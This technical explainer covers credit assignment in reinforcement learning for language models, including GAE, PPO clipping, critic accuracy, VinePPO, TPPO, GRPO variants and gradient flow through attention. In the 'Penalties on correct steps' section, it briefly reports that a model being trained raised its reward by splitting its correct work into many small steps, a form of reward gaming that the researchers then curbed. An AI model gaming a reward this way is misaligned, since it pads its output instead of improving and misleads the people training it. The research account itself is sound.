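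λ controls this trade-off between bias and variance. The average gradient is correct regardless of how bad the critic is only when λ is 1. Schulman and colleagues considered bias more harmful than variance. More samples reduce variance, but a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. They also noted that a λ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate, while a discount factor γ below 1 adds bias even with a perfect critic. This is one reason to reduce variance by lowering λ and leave γ at 1.

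### How the outcome reaches early tokens

The score for the answer enters the formula only through the last residual. For a token k places before the end, GAE multiplies that residual by λ to the power k. When λ is 0.95, the weight is 0.60 10 tokens from the end and 0.08 at 50. At 100 tokens it is about 0.006, which *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research group, describes as effectively zero. In a long answer, the first few hundred tokens therefore receive almost nothing directly from the score.

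*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces the choice of λ = 0.95 to older uses of PPO in simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate throughout an episode and the total is very noisy. A short λ-weighted sum can work well there because it usually contains some real rewards. But in a mathematical proof that is rewarded only at the end, the sum mostly contains changes in the critic's predictions.

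The outcome can still reach an early token through the critic. After each batch, the program trains the critic towards a target for each prefix:

target = Aₜ + V_old(before token t), critic's loss = ½ × (V(before token t) − target)²

V_old is the prediction saved when the policy generated the answer, and the advantage comes from GAE. Their sum is a better estimate of the reward to come than V_old alone, because it includes some of what happened next.

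If λ is 0 and the critic again starts by predicting 0.7 throughout the Sydney answer, the target for each of the first three prefixes is the prediction one token later, also 0.7, so those predictions don't change. The target for the prefix "It is Sydney" is 0. After enough answers like this one, the critic predicts about 0.1 at that prefix. The residual at "Sydney" is then −0.6, and the policy update penalises the word that made the answer wrong. The advantage formula is unchanged, but the critic now predicts the failure one token earlier.

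The blame doesn't keep moving back to "It", because some answers that begin "It is" continue with "Canberra" and earn 1. If the model writes "Canberra" two thirds of the time and "Sydney" one third, and the values after these words are 1 and 0.1, the correct prediction after "It is" is their weighted average, 0.7. The blame ends up on the word that separates the good answers from the bad ones if the critic learns to tell them apart, which is often difficult.

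A long answer may need many updates for this to happen. The process isn't strictly one token at a time, because λ is usually above 0 and changing the critic's weights affects its predictions for many similar prefixes. But λ also weakens the direct signal in the critic's training, because the critic's target includes the advantage. At 100 tokens from the end, the outcome again has a weight of only 0.006 in the target, and the rest comes from the critic's own predictions.

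Yuan and colleagues therefore used two settings, 0.95 for the policy's advantages and 1 for the critic's targets. With λ at 1, the target for each prefix is simply the total of the rewards that followed it:

target = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

The critic then learns the value of every prefix in the answer from the outcome in a single update, while the policy still gets less noisy advantages. They argue that the critic doesn't need the noise reduction because the outcome is one bounded score instead of a long accumulation of rewards.

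They also changed how the critic starts. RLHF projects commonly copy it from the reward model, which also outputs a number for a piece of text. But a reward model tends to give low outputs for unfinished answers, so a critic copied from it makes predictions that rise as the answer gets longer, even when the added text hasn't improved it. The rises produce positive residuals, and PPO adds up more of them for an early token than for a late one. In their experiments on long reasoning, this bias made answers much shorter and accuracy fell. To prevent this, they first froze the policy, had it write answers, and trained the critic on the outcomes until its predictions settled. Then they began to train the policy.

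Ordinary PPO scored 5.6 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students. With both changes it scored 49.0, and tests that removed one change at a time showed that each was essential.

*VAPO* kept both changes and adjusted the policy's λ to the length l of each answer:

λ = 1 − 1 / (αl)

The weights in the GAE sum add up to about 1 / (1 − λ), which is 20 when λ is 0.95, so an advantage depends mainly on the next few dozen tokens whether the answer has 100 tokens or 10,000. The new formula makes this total proportional to the answer's length. If α is 0.05, a 1,000-token answer has a λ of 0.98 and a total weight of 50, and a 10,000-token answer has a λ of 0.998 and a total weight of 500. The score then directly affects about the same fraction of every answer. The first token's advantage still depends almost entirely on the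 critic, because the score's weight in it is only about two billionths (0.98 to the power 1,000, for the shorter answer). This and several other changes raised PPO's score on the 2024 AIME from 5 to 60, more than ten points above DAPO, the GRPO variant.

### What the policy receives

PPO treats the computed advantages as fixed numbers during the policy update and doesn't differentiate through them. The policy never receives the score as input either. Training makes each token the policy wrote more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, by an amount that depends on the advantage's size.

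PPO can therefore reinforce or penalize tokens for the same reward, depending on what the critic predicted. With λ at 1, an answer that scores 0.5 has positive advantages where the critic predicted 0.2 and negative advantages where it predicted 0.9. If the critic correctly predicts 0 for a problem the model cannot solve, a failed answer that earns 0 produces no update.

Many implementations also whiten the advantages by subtracting the mean over all tokens in the batch and dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps the size of updates steady. Subtracting the mean can change the sign of a token's advantage. If the Sydney answer were the whole batch and λ were 0.95, the mean would be −0.52. The full stop's advantage of −0.10 would become positive, so training would reinforce it because its penalty was smaller than average. In a batch of hundreds of answers the mean is usually much closer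 to 0, but training can still slightly reinforce a token that had a small penalty.

The critic is trained on the outcome itself. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used separate networks for the critic and the policy, so the critic's loss did not change the policy's weights. Some implementations save memory by attaching the critic's output to the policy network, so training the critic also changes weights that the policy uses to generate text.

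### Reusing answers, and the limit on each step

PPO usually takes several steps on the same batch, and after the first one, the answers no longer come from exactly the current policy. PPO corrects for this with a probability ratio for each token:

ρₜ = P_new(yₜ | prefix) / P_old(yₜ | prefix)

P_old is the token's probability when the policy wrote the answer, and P_new is its current probability. The ratio P_new/P_old starts at 1. If "Sydney" starts with a probability of 0.33 and a few training steps lower it to 0.30, its ratio is 0.91. Huang and colleagues turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it would change the probabilities from one pass to the next, so the ratio would not start at 1.

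If the program simply maximised ρₜ × Aₜ, it could keep pushing a token in the same direction for as long as it reused the batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, added a limit. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

min(ρₜ × Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aₜ)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest bound. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Where the minimum selects a clipped term, the objective doesn't depend on the current probability, so the token's gradient is zero. Otherwise the gradient is

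ρₜ × Aₜ × ∇log P_new(yₜ | prefix)

On the first step, when ρ is 1, this is the ordinary policy gradient from the previous section with the advantage as the weight. The effect of the minimum depends on the sign of the advantage:

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | raises the token | raises the token | no gradient |
| Negative | no gradient | lowers the token | lowers the token |

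"Sydney" has a probability of 0.33 and an advantage of −0.7. Training lowers the probability until it passes 0.8 × 0.33, about 0.27, and then the penalty stops. If the probability has instead risen to 0.50, the ratio ρ is 1.5, and the two terms are 1.5 × (−0.7) = −1.05 and 1.2 × (−0.7) = −0.84. The minimum is −1.05, the unclipped term, so the penalty keeps its full gradient. The formula multiplies by ρ, so the push is 1.5 times as strong as at the start.

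A penalised token can become more likely because all tokens share the same weights. The batch might include a question about Australia's largest city, where "Sydney" is correct, and reinforcing the word there might also raise its probability here. Schulman and colleagues wanted the limit to ignore a change in probability only when the change would improve the objective. The limit therefore removes the incentive to move a probability further in the intended direction, but training can still lower a penalised token's probability after it has risen, or raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage after it has fallen.

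PPO does not cap the gradient for a penalised token whose ratio ρ has risen. At a ratio of 3, the gradient would be three times as strong as at a ratio of 1. For a reinforced token, the corresponding case is a ratio close to 0, where multiplying by ρ makes the gradient weaker.

Clipping doesn't stop the probability of "Sydney" from falling below 0.27. Below that bound, the token's own gradient is zero, but updates to other tokens can still lower its probability. Each batch also sets a new bound, so if ten batches each penalised "Sydney" down to the bound, its probability would fall to about a tenth of the original value.

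Because the limit is a ratio, it also affects rare and common tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper bound at 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because the bound would be 1.08. Ordinary clipping can therefore slow the discovery of unusual but useful words without restraining words that are already very likely. *VAPO* follows DAPO in raising the upper bound and leaving the lower one unchanged, so the probability of rare tokens can rise further before it is clipped. Widening the lower bound as well would let penalties push token probabilities towards 0, which would reduce the variety of sampled answers.

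Lambert describes a related problem with tokens that matter but start out unlikely, such as a key step in reasoning. If such a token's ratio passes the upper bound, it gets no gradient from the remaining steps on that batch. A newer algorithm, CISPO, limits the ratio used as a weight but keeps a gradient for every token.

The original evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robotics tasks. Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that 0 was a random policy and 1 was the best result on each task. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. Those policies were small networks trained from scratch. In the RLHF experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, the policy was already a competent language model,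 and removing clipping didn't hurt performance, so clipping probably matters less when the updates are already small.

### Settings in published work

These are the settings for OpenAI's two early RLHF projects and for the open reproduction of the first. A dash marks a setting missing from the paper's training details.

| Setting | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Ouyang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
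|---|---|---|---|
| Answers over the whole run | 1 million | 256,000 | 1 million |
| Answers per batch | 512 or 256, by model size | 512 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Discount γ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GAE λ | 0.95 | – | 0.95 |
| Clipping ε | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Critic's starting point | reward model | reward model | reward model |

Clipping can take effect even with one pass over the batch. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch into eight parts and took a step on each, so the policy had changed by the second part. If the batch isn't split and there is only one pass, the ratio is always 1 and PPO is a policy gradient with GAE. Lambert gives two to six passes as the usual range and warns that the answers are too out of date beyond about six.

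Ouyang and colleagues also used a 6-billion-parameter critic for every policy, including the 175-billion-parameter one, which was about 30 times the size of its critic. Using the same critic size made it easier to compare policies of different sizes. They also avoided a larger critic because their 175-billion-parameter reward models had been less stable in training, which made them worse starting points for a critic.

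The critic increases the memory needed for training. PPO with a reward model keeps the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model in memory together. Lambert estimates that four 7-billion-parameter models take about 56 gigabytes, not counting the additional memory needed to train them. GRPO has no critic, which saves a quarter of those 56 gigabytes.

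## How accurate the division is in practice

A real critic, unlike the one in the Sydney example, has to learn its predictions from final scores. Researchers can check how well it has learned because a language model can restart from any point in an answer. They cut the answer off at that point, have the policy finish it many times, and measure the fraction of completions that are correct. If a checker scores answers 0 or 1, this fraction is a direct estimate of the prefix's value.

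### Testing the critic with fresh completions

In *VinePPO* (2025), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues tested the critic's predictions for DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained with PPO on competition mathematics. They split the model's solutions into reasoning steps and sampled 256 completions from each step to get a reference value. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to about 65% during training. The critic often gave high values to prefixes that almost never led to a correct answer, and low values to prefixes that usually did.

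The critic did worse at comparing alternatives. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. Its accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from guessing for most of training and improved only slightly.

These critics' explained variance, a standard measure of how well predictions fit the outcomes, was between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect, so they did not look undertrained. But a critic can do well on this measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two next steps on the same problem.

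The reference values also showed that most steps barely changed the chance of success, so a critic has to identify the few that matter.

VinePPO estimates values by sampling completions instead of using a critic. At the start of each reasoning step, the policy generates nine completions, and their average score is used as the value of the prefix. The step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. If four of the nine completions that start before a step succeed, and eight of the nine that start after it succeed, each token in the step gets an advantage of 8/9 − 4/9, or about +0.44. VinePPO uses these extra completions only to estimate values and doesn't train on them.

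Nine samples give a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.17 if the true value is 0.5. But the estimate is unbiased, so its errors average out over many answers, whereas a critic can make the same mistake every time.

VinePPO was more accurate on the test problems than PPO, GRPO and RLOO, for both models and both datasets in the study. Its sampling made each training iteration take up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. It still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took on the larger model, and a third of the time on the smaller one.

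The comparison between VinePPO and PPO tests two changes together, more accurate values and a more local way of using them. The PPO runs used λ = 1, so each advantage was the final reward minus a prediction, while VinePPO used the change in value across one step. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gain to better values, since they kept PPO's other settings. The solutions were at most 1,024 tokens long. Sampling nine completions at every step would take far more compute for answers of tens of thousands of tokens, so later work has tried to improve the critic instead.

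### Critics that miss changes in value

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *TPPO* whether a critic at least predicts the direction in which value changes during an answer. They took answers from Qwen3-8B-Base at several stages of PPO training, marked nine points in each answer, and sampled 128 completions from each point to estimate its value. They then compared the changes between neighbouring points with the critic's predictions. The critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time at the first stage and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance.

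In one answer, the model correctly derived sin²x = 0 but then wrongly concluded that x = 0 was the only solution. The chance of success fell by 0.992 at that claim, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

Such errors matter even at λ = 1, because two neighbouring tokens' advantages then differ by exactly the change in the prediction:

Aₜ − Aₜ₊₁ = V(before token t+1) − V(before token t)

If the critic's value estimate rises at a token that lowered the true value, that token gets a higher advantage than the token after it.

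Measurement noise could explain part of the poor result, since many real changes are so small that their direction is hard to establish. But an ordinary critic was still right only 51.2% of the time in a related test that left out the noisiest comparisons.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, tracking-value PPO or TPPO, has the critic predict changes and add them up. It relies on Bayes' rule. When the reward is 0 or 1, the value V is a probability of success, and its log-odds are log(V / (1 − V)). Each new token changes the log-odds by

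log [P(token | prefix, the answer succeeds) / P(token | prefix, the answer fails)]

A token raises the value if it is more common in successful answers than in failed ones, and lowers it if it is less common. In the Sydney example, the value fell from 0.7 to 0.1, so the log-odds fell from 0.85 to −2.20. This drop of 3.04 means that "Sydney" is 21 times as likely to follow "It is" in answers that fail as in answers that succeed.

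The TPPO critic outputs one number at each position, adds it to all the earlier ones, and applies the sigmoid function to the total to get a value. Like an ordinary critic, it learns from the final score alone, so it needs no extra answers or labels for individual steps.

These are the average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks after training with eight answers per prompt:

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
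|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

The gains over PPO, 7.0 and 8.4 points, are large compared with the improvement in tracking. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics on answers from the same fixed policy, the new design raised directional accuracy only from 50.7% to 52.7%, so some of the benefit must come from elsewhere. The TPPO critic's values were also closer to the sampled ones at every position tested. An ordinary critic improved on standard PPO when it used TPPO's loss function and kept its predictions between 0 and 1, though it didn't match TPPO.

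### Showing the critic other answers

An ordinary critic has to infer both the correct answer and the policy's likely continuation from the prefix. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, from November 2026, provides evidence about both by giving the critic up to 31 other answers to the same problem, each marked right or wrong. The share of correct answers indicates how hard the problem is for this policy, and the answers themselves show where attempts tend to go wrong. In the experiments, the marked answers helped the critic more than the correct solution, which contains no information about how the policy tends to answer.

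The policy never receives this information during training, so it doesn't need it afterward. The critic must not receive the rest of the answer it is evaluating, or that answer's score. If it did, it could predict the score, and at λ = 1 every advantage would be zero. When the researchers tried this, the critic reached zero training loss, but its predictions did not correlate with useful token values.

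Researchers compared predictions with the results of eight fresh completions at points throughout an answer. The extra answers cut the average error from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle third, and from 0.05 to 0.02 in the last third.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, then trained on 1,024 answers. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME depended on both the critic and λ:

| Training method | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0 |
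|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary critic | 17.3 | 11.5 |
| PPO, critic that sees other answers | 16.6 | 29.3 |

The model scored 9.5 before this training, and GRPO brought it to 19.0. The better critic made no real difference at λ = 0.99. At λ = 0, where PPO relies on the critic most, the better critic gave by far the best result, and the ordinary critic gave the worst. Inaccurate critics may therefore be why earlier studies of language models often found that λ = 1 worked best.

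The comparison with GRPO somewhat favours the new method, because its critic was first trained on a large set of scored answers that GRPO did not use. The ordinary critic was trained on the same set, so this extra data can't explain the difference between the two critics. The experiment covers one small model and one short round of training with a fixed critic. In a longer run, the critic would have to adapt as the policy changed.

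### GRPO: the same advantage for every token

GRPO doesn't try to divide the reward within an answer. It gives each answer in a group a single advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two answers out of eight are right, with right answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The program copies each answer's advantage to all of its tokens, so in a right answer the decisive step, the filler words and any mistake the model later corrected all get +1.73.

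Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare results. If only one of the eight answers were right, its advantage would be +2.65. If all eight were right or all eight wrong, their rewards would be equal, so every advantage would be zero.

GRPO doesn't distinguish which parts of a single answer mattered, but comparing answers can recover some of that information. Suppose both right answers and two of the six wrong ones begin by factoring the equation, while the other four begin by guessing a solution. The advantages on the factoring opening add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.31, and those on the guessing opening add up to −4 × 0.58 = −2.31. Training therefore favours factoring, even though it penalised that opening in two answers. If all eight answers began with the same sentence, the advantages on that sentence would add up to zero.

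This counting works only while answers share the same prefix. Long answers soon all diverge from one another, and the pushes can then cancel only through the network's shared weights, when an update from one answer also affects similar steps in others.

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) provides some evidence that this is enough. Its method samples only one answer per prompt and subtracts the average reward of the whole batch. The researchers compared 128 prompts with one answer each against 32 prompts with four answers each, keeping other settings the same. Over 30 evaluations on AIME problems, the single-answer version scored an average of 0.43 points higher, which is less than the usual change from one evaluation to the next.

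Models trained with GRPO, which has no critic, were also slightly more accurate than those trained with ordinary PPO on Wang and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks. If an ordinary critic's estimates barely distinguish helpful steps from unhelpful ones, removing the critic does little harm to training.

### Penalties on correct steps

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when the answer is wrong, it penalises the correct steps too. If a model sets up a problem correctly, makes three valid deductions and gets the fourth wrong, GRPO penalises the setup and the valid deductions as much as the mistake.

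In *Save the Good Prefix* (January 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues examined a sample of 3,000 wrong answers from training and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the steps before the error made up 34% of the answer.

They then tested whether these correct openings were useful. The model made 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME. The researchers cut each wrong answer off before its first error and had the model continue from there 32 times. On eight problems where every original attempt had failed, at least one continuation succeeded. This overstates the value of the openings, because a problem with 32 wrong answers could get up to 1,024 continuations, and the model might also have succeeded with that many attempts from scratch. But it shows that training can penalise openings from which the model can reach a correct answer.

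However, a penalty can be appropriate even for a correct step. A valid deduction can lead into a calculation that the model usually gets wrong, in which case the actual chance of success falls at that step.

Liu and colleagues' method uses a separate model, trained to grade reasoning steps, to find the first error in each wrong answer. It gives the tokens before that error a reward of 0.5 instead of 0, then subtracts the group average from every token's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose again that two answers out of eight are right, and that a third of each wrong answer comes before its first error. The average reward is 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17 for a wrong answer and 0.375 for the whole group. Tokens in right answers then get 1 − 0.375 = +0.625. In wrong answers, tokens before the first error get 0.5 − 0.375 = +0.125, and those from the error onwards get 0 − 0.375 = −0.375.

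If most answers in the group are right, the average can exceed 0.5 and the correct openings still get a penalty. For models that are already capable, the researchers suggest raising these negative advantages to zero. Unlike GRPO, the method also produces a training signal when every answer in the group is wrong.

In the first version of the method, the model could increase its reward by splitting its work before the error into many small steps, and its answers became full of them. Giving no reward for the last part of that correct work greatly reduced this splitting.

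Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.7 with GRPO to 35.4 for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 36.6 to 38.0 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The gain was larger when the models could make many attempts. With 128 attempts per AIME problem, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 59.9% of the problems at least once, up from 53.3% with GRPO. One would expect this if ordinary GRPO suppresses promising approaches that happened to fail.

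The grading model's scores helped only when training applied them to the right part of the answer. When the researchers instead averaged the scores into the reward for the whole answer, both of these models did worse than with GRPO.

Hu and colleagues tried a less resource-intensive way to avoid penalising harmless tokens. They ranked the tokens in each failed answer by entropy, which is high where the model was unsure what to write next, and penalised only the highest-ranked ones. In a sample of failed attempts at computer terminal tasks, 72% of the places that annotators marked as causing the failure were in the top fifth by entropy.

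They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was learning to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. Successful answers kept all their tokens.

| Share of failed answers' tokens penalised | Best accuracy | Tool calls per answer late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.0 | 3.30 |
| 90% | 39.4 | 3.72 |
| 20% | 32.2 | 0.03 |
| 0% | 13.1 | 0.00 |

Exempting the 10% of tokens that the model was most sure of from penalties helped a little. Exempting the top 80% made the model stop using the tool, even though the remaining penalties covered the places where most failures seem to begin. On mathematics without a tool, penalising 20%, 90% or 100% of the tokens gave results within about one point of each other at every evaluation. These results show that penalties on seemingly harmless tokens can help keep training stable. They don't rule out a benefit from more precise penalties, because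 entropy, the measure of the model's uncertainty, is only a rough guide to where an answer went wrong.

### When finer credit is worth the trouble

Dividing the reward more finely can make training worse if the reward is unreliable. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward model's score for a whole answer contains too little information to judge individual tokens, so trying to do so mostly amplifies the score's errors. The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B on human preferences and divided the score among sentences, among tokens, or among sentences first and then among the tokens in each. With high learning rates, dividing the score directly among tokens was more likely to make early training unstable than dividing it among sentences. The two-stage division gave the highest final reward.

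A checker's verdict is less noisy, but in tasks with several turns, one verdict may have to cover dozens of separate decisions. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict values for both whole turns and individual tokens. Each token's advantage is its turn's advantage plus a correction for how the token compares with the others in that turn. On simulated household tasks and a shopping website, this worked better than using either kind of value alone. A critic with only the first two of the original network's 28 layers gave better results than the full version and cut the time spent on the critic by about 90%.

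The turn-and-token method completed 95.5% of the household tasks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hu and colleagues started from the same model but used no critic and assigned one advantage to the whole attempt. Their model completed 98.3% of tasks in familiar settings and 96.5% in new ones. This shows that a model can score highly on these tasks without separate credit for each turn or token. It doesn't show that using one advantage is better, because the two projects trained their models differently. Hu and colleagues say that a learned value model could still improve credit assignment in tasks with several turns.

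Averaging over many answers is therefore a reasonable choice when the only alternative is an ordinary critic, but VinePPO and the critic that saw other answers both learned more from the same number of training answers. This advantage matters most when answers are long, though both methods then take a lot of computation, since VinePPO samples nine completions per step and the critic reads 31 other answers. The direct evidence for better critics also comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics.

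## How gradients reach earlier positions inside the network

PPO, GRPO and VinePPO give each token an advantage, which multiplies the gradient of that token's log-probability. A late part of an answer can affect an early part through these advantages. It can also do so through backpropagation, which carries the gradient of a late token's log-probability back through the network into the computation at earlier positions. Both can be described as "gradients flowing back to earlier tokens", but only the advantage depends on the reward.

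### The route through attention

Nearly all language models are transformers, which run the same stack of layers at every position in the text. At the word "is", for example, the network starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents "is". Each layer turns the list from the layer below into a new one. These lists are called hidden states, and the top one determines the logits for the next token.

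Positions exchange information only through attention. Each layer computes a key and a value for every position from that position's hidden state in the layer below. It also computes a query for each later position, and the match between that query and an earlier position's key determines how much of the earlier position's value the later position receives.

In the earlier example, a user asked for the capital of Australia and the model answered "It is Sydney." The network computes the probability of "Sydney" at the position of "is". To change that probability, training works backwards:

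log P("Sydney") ← logits at "is" ← hidden states at "is" ← keys and values at "Australia" ← lower hidden states at "Australia" ← weights

The gradient therefore includes the effect of the computation at "Australia" on the probability of "Sydney", several tokens later. The signal can also pass through positions in between. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the full gradient as a sum over all such chains of positions. With three positions in between, there are up to eight chains, and backpropagation adds them up without listing them.

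The route ends wherever the program drew a token. The hidden states at "It" produced logits, the program drew "is" from them, and the embedding of "is" became the next input:

log P("Sydney") ← hidden states at "is" ← embedding of "is" ← [cut: random draw] ← logits at "It"

Training treats "is" as given, so log P("Sydney") has zero gradient with respect to the logits at "It". Its gradient with respect to the top hidden state at "It" is also zero, because attention in each layer uses hidden states from the layer below, so no later position uses the top one. The top hidden state can influence later text only through the sampled token.

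On average, the advantage makes up for this cut. The advantage on "is" depends on what followed, so over many answers it adjusts the logits at "It", from which "is" was sampled, according to that token's effect on the reward. *GradAlign* (2026) proves that the resulting gradient estimate is correct on average for plain policy gradients with fresh answers and rewards of 0 or 1, but the estimate is noisy.

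Some researchers instead make it possible for gradients to pass through the sampling step. Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, replaces token sampling with a smooth approximation and backpropagates through it. The drawback of such alternatives to REINFORCE, according to *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026), is that they either give biased gradients or replace the discrete distribution with a smooth one.

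### Imitation training uses the same route

Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the update from one answer is

sum over tokens j of Aⱼ × [sum over all positions i before token j of ∇ᵢ log P(yⱼ | prefix)]

Here ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the weights as used at position i. The network uses the same weights at every position, so training adds these gradients together. The position just before token j contributes directly, and all earlier positions contribute through attention.

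In imitation training, every Aⱼ is +1 and the rest of the formula stays the same. Training on the demonstration "It is Canberra." therefore also changes the computation at "Australia", in whatever way makes "Canberra" more likely. In reinforcement learning, Aⱼ can take other values, including negative ones, and the model writes the text itself.

The Sydney answer shows the difference between the two effects. With λ at 0, "It" and "is" had advantages of zero, so the update doesn't directly raise or lower their probabilities. "Sydney" had an advantage of −0.6, so the update changes the computation at "It", "is" and "Australia" to make "Sydney" less likely.

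In GRPO, all the tokens in an answer have the same advantage. The whole gradient for that answer, including the part that passes through attention, is therefore the imitation gradient multiplied by the advantage. If the advantage is −0.58, training moves the weights in the opposite direction from imitation, which makes the answer less likely. The part that passes through attention therefore doesn't help identify which tokens caused the answer to succeed or fail.

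janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, drew a distinction that helps here. Next-token training does reward a network for preparing information that later predictions will need. But the training text already exists, so the network gains nothing by predicting a token that would make the rest of the text easier to predict. janus calls this consequence-blindness. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* later pointed out that it no longer holds for models such as OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Such a model's tokens become part of its own input, and training rewards it for where they lead. That change comes from the advantage, since the attention route was there all along.

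### Blocking the route

Wu, Morris and Levine trained "myopic" transformers to test how much a network depends on gradients from later losses. In these models, later positions could still use earlier hidden states, but the gradients of their losses could not change how the network computed those states.

Two hypotheses could explain why hidden states contain information that is useful later. Under pre-caching, the network computes something now because it will help later, even if it doesn't help with the next token. Under breadcrumbs, the features that help with the next token happen to be useful later as well. Myopic training prevents pre-caching but not breadcrumbs, so the gap in loss between myopic and ordinary networks measures how much pre-caching matters.

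The first experiment used a task that needs pre-caching. A two-layer network sees a series of random numbers x. At each position, the target is usually the current number, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The easy solution is to compute each sine when its number arrives and add up the stored results later. Even with p at 0.01, where most of the sines are never needed, the ordinary network reached a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero. A simple linear readout could also recover sin(10x) from the ordinary network's first layer, as expected if the network computed the sines in advance.

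On real text, the gap was much smaller. These are the losses of networks with the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2, trained from scratch on short web passages:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, using an ordinary network's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Myopic training kept most of the benefit of earlier text, which is evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The third row measures how much preparing for later tokens worsens the current prediction. A network improved by only 0.02 when a separate network did all the preparation.

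Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap widened with size from 70 million upwards. All of these models had ordinary training first, so some of the gap could come from disrupting what they had already learned. janus reported the same trend in informal experiments with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but gave no figures.

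Pre-caching also matters more for some tasks. Wu and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros. The myopic network got 39% of the hardest problems right when the numbers were padded to five digits, but only 5% when they were padded to ten. The ordinary network improved to 99% with the longer padding. It had apparently learned to use the positions of the extra zeros for intermediate work, which myopic training does not encourage.

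### Later evidence on planning ahead

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) identified a third source of features that don't help predict the next token. The network uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns at one position also appears at others. The researchers studied a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which is known to develop an internal picture of the board. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so the next-move loss doesn't directly train the network to represent them. The network represented them anyway, though less accurately, and both pre-caching and the shared weights contributed.

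Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny models on children's stories and found a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues had, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for ordinary training. Part of the difference may arise because they also stopped later losses from training the weights that compute keys and values from earlier hidden states, which Wu and colleagues had allowed. Blocking those gradients makes it harder for a network to learn to retrieve earlier information. Parts of speech and grammatical roles were still about as easy to read from the myopic models' hidden states as from the ordinary models', so simple syntax doesn't need pre-caching.

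If preparing for later tokens competes with predicting the next one, separating the two should help. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) inserted an extra position after every token. The extra position predicts the next token, and the original one stores information for later. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. Much of the gain came from the additional computation, because a version with the extra positions but no separation also improved. The separation itself lowered the loss by about 0.02 at every model size. Wu and colleagues' estimate of how much preparation worsens next-token prediction was also 0.02, although the two experiments don't measure quite the same thing.

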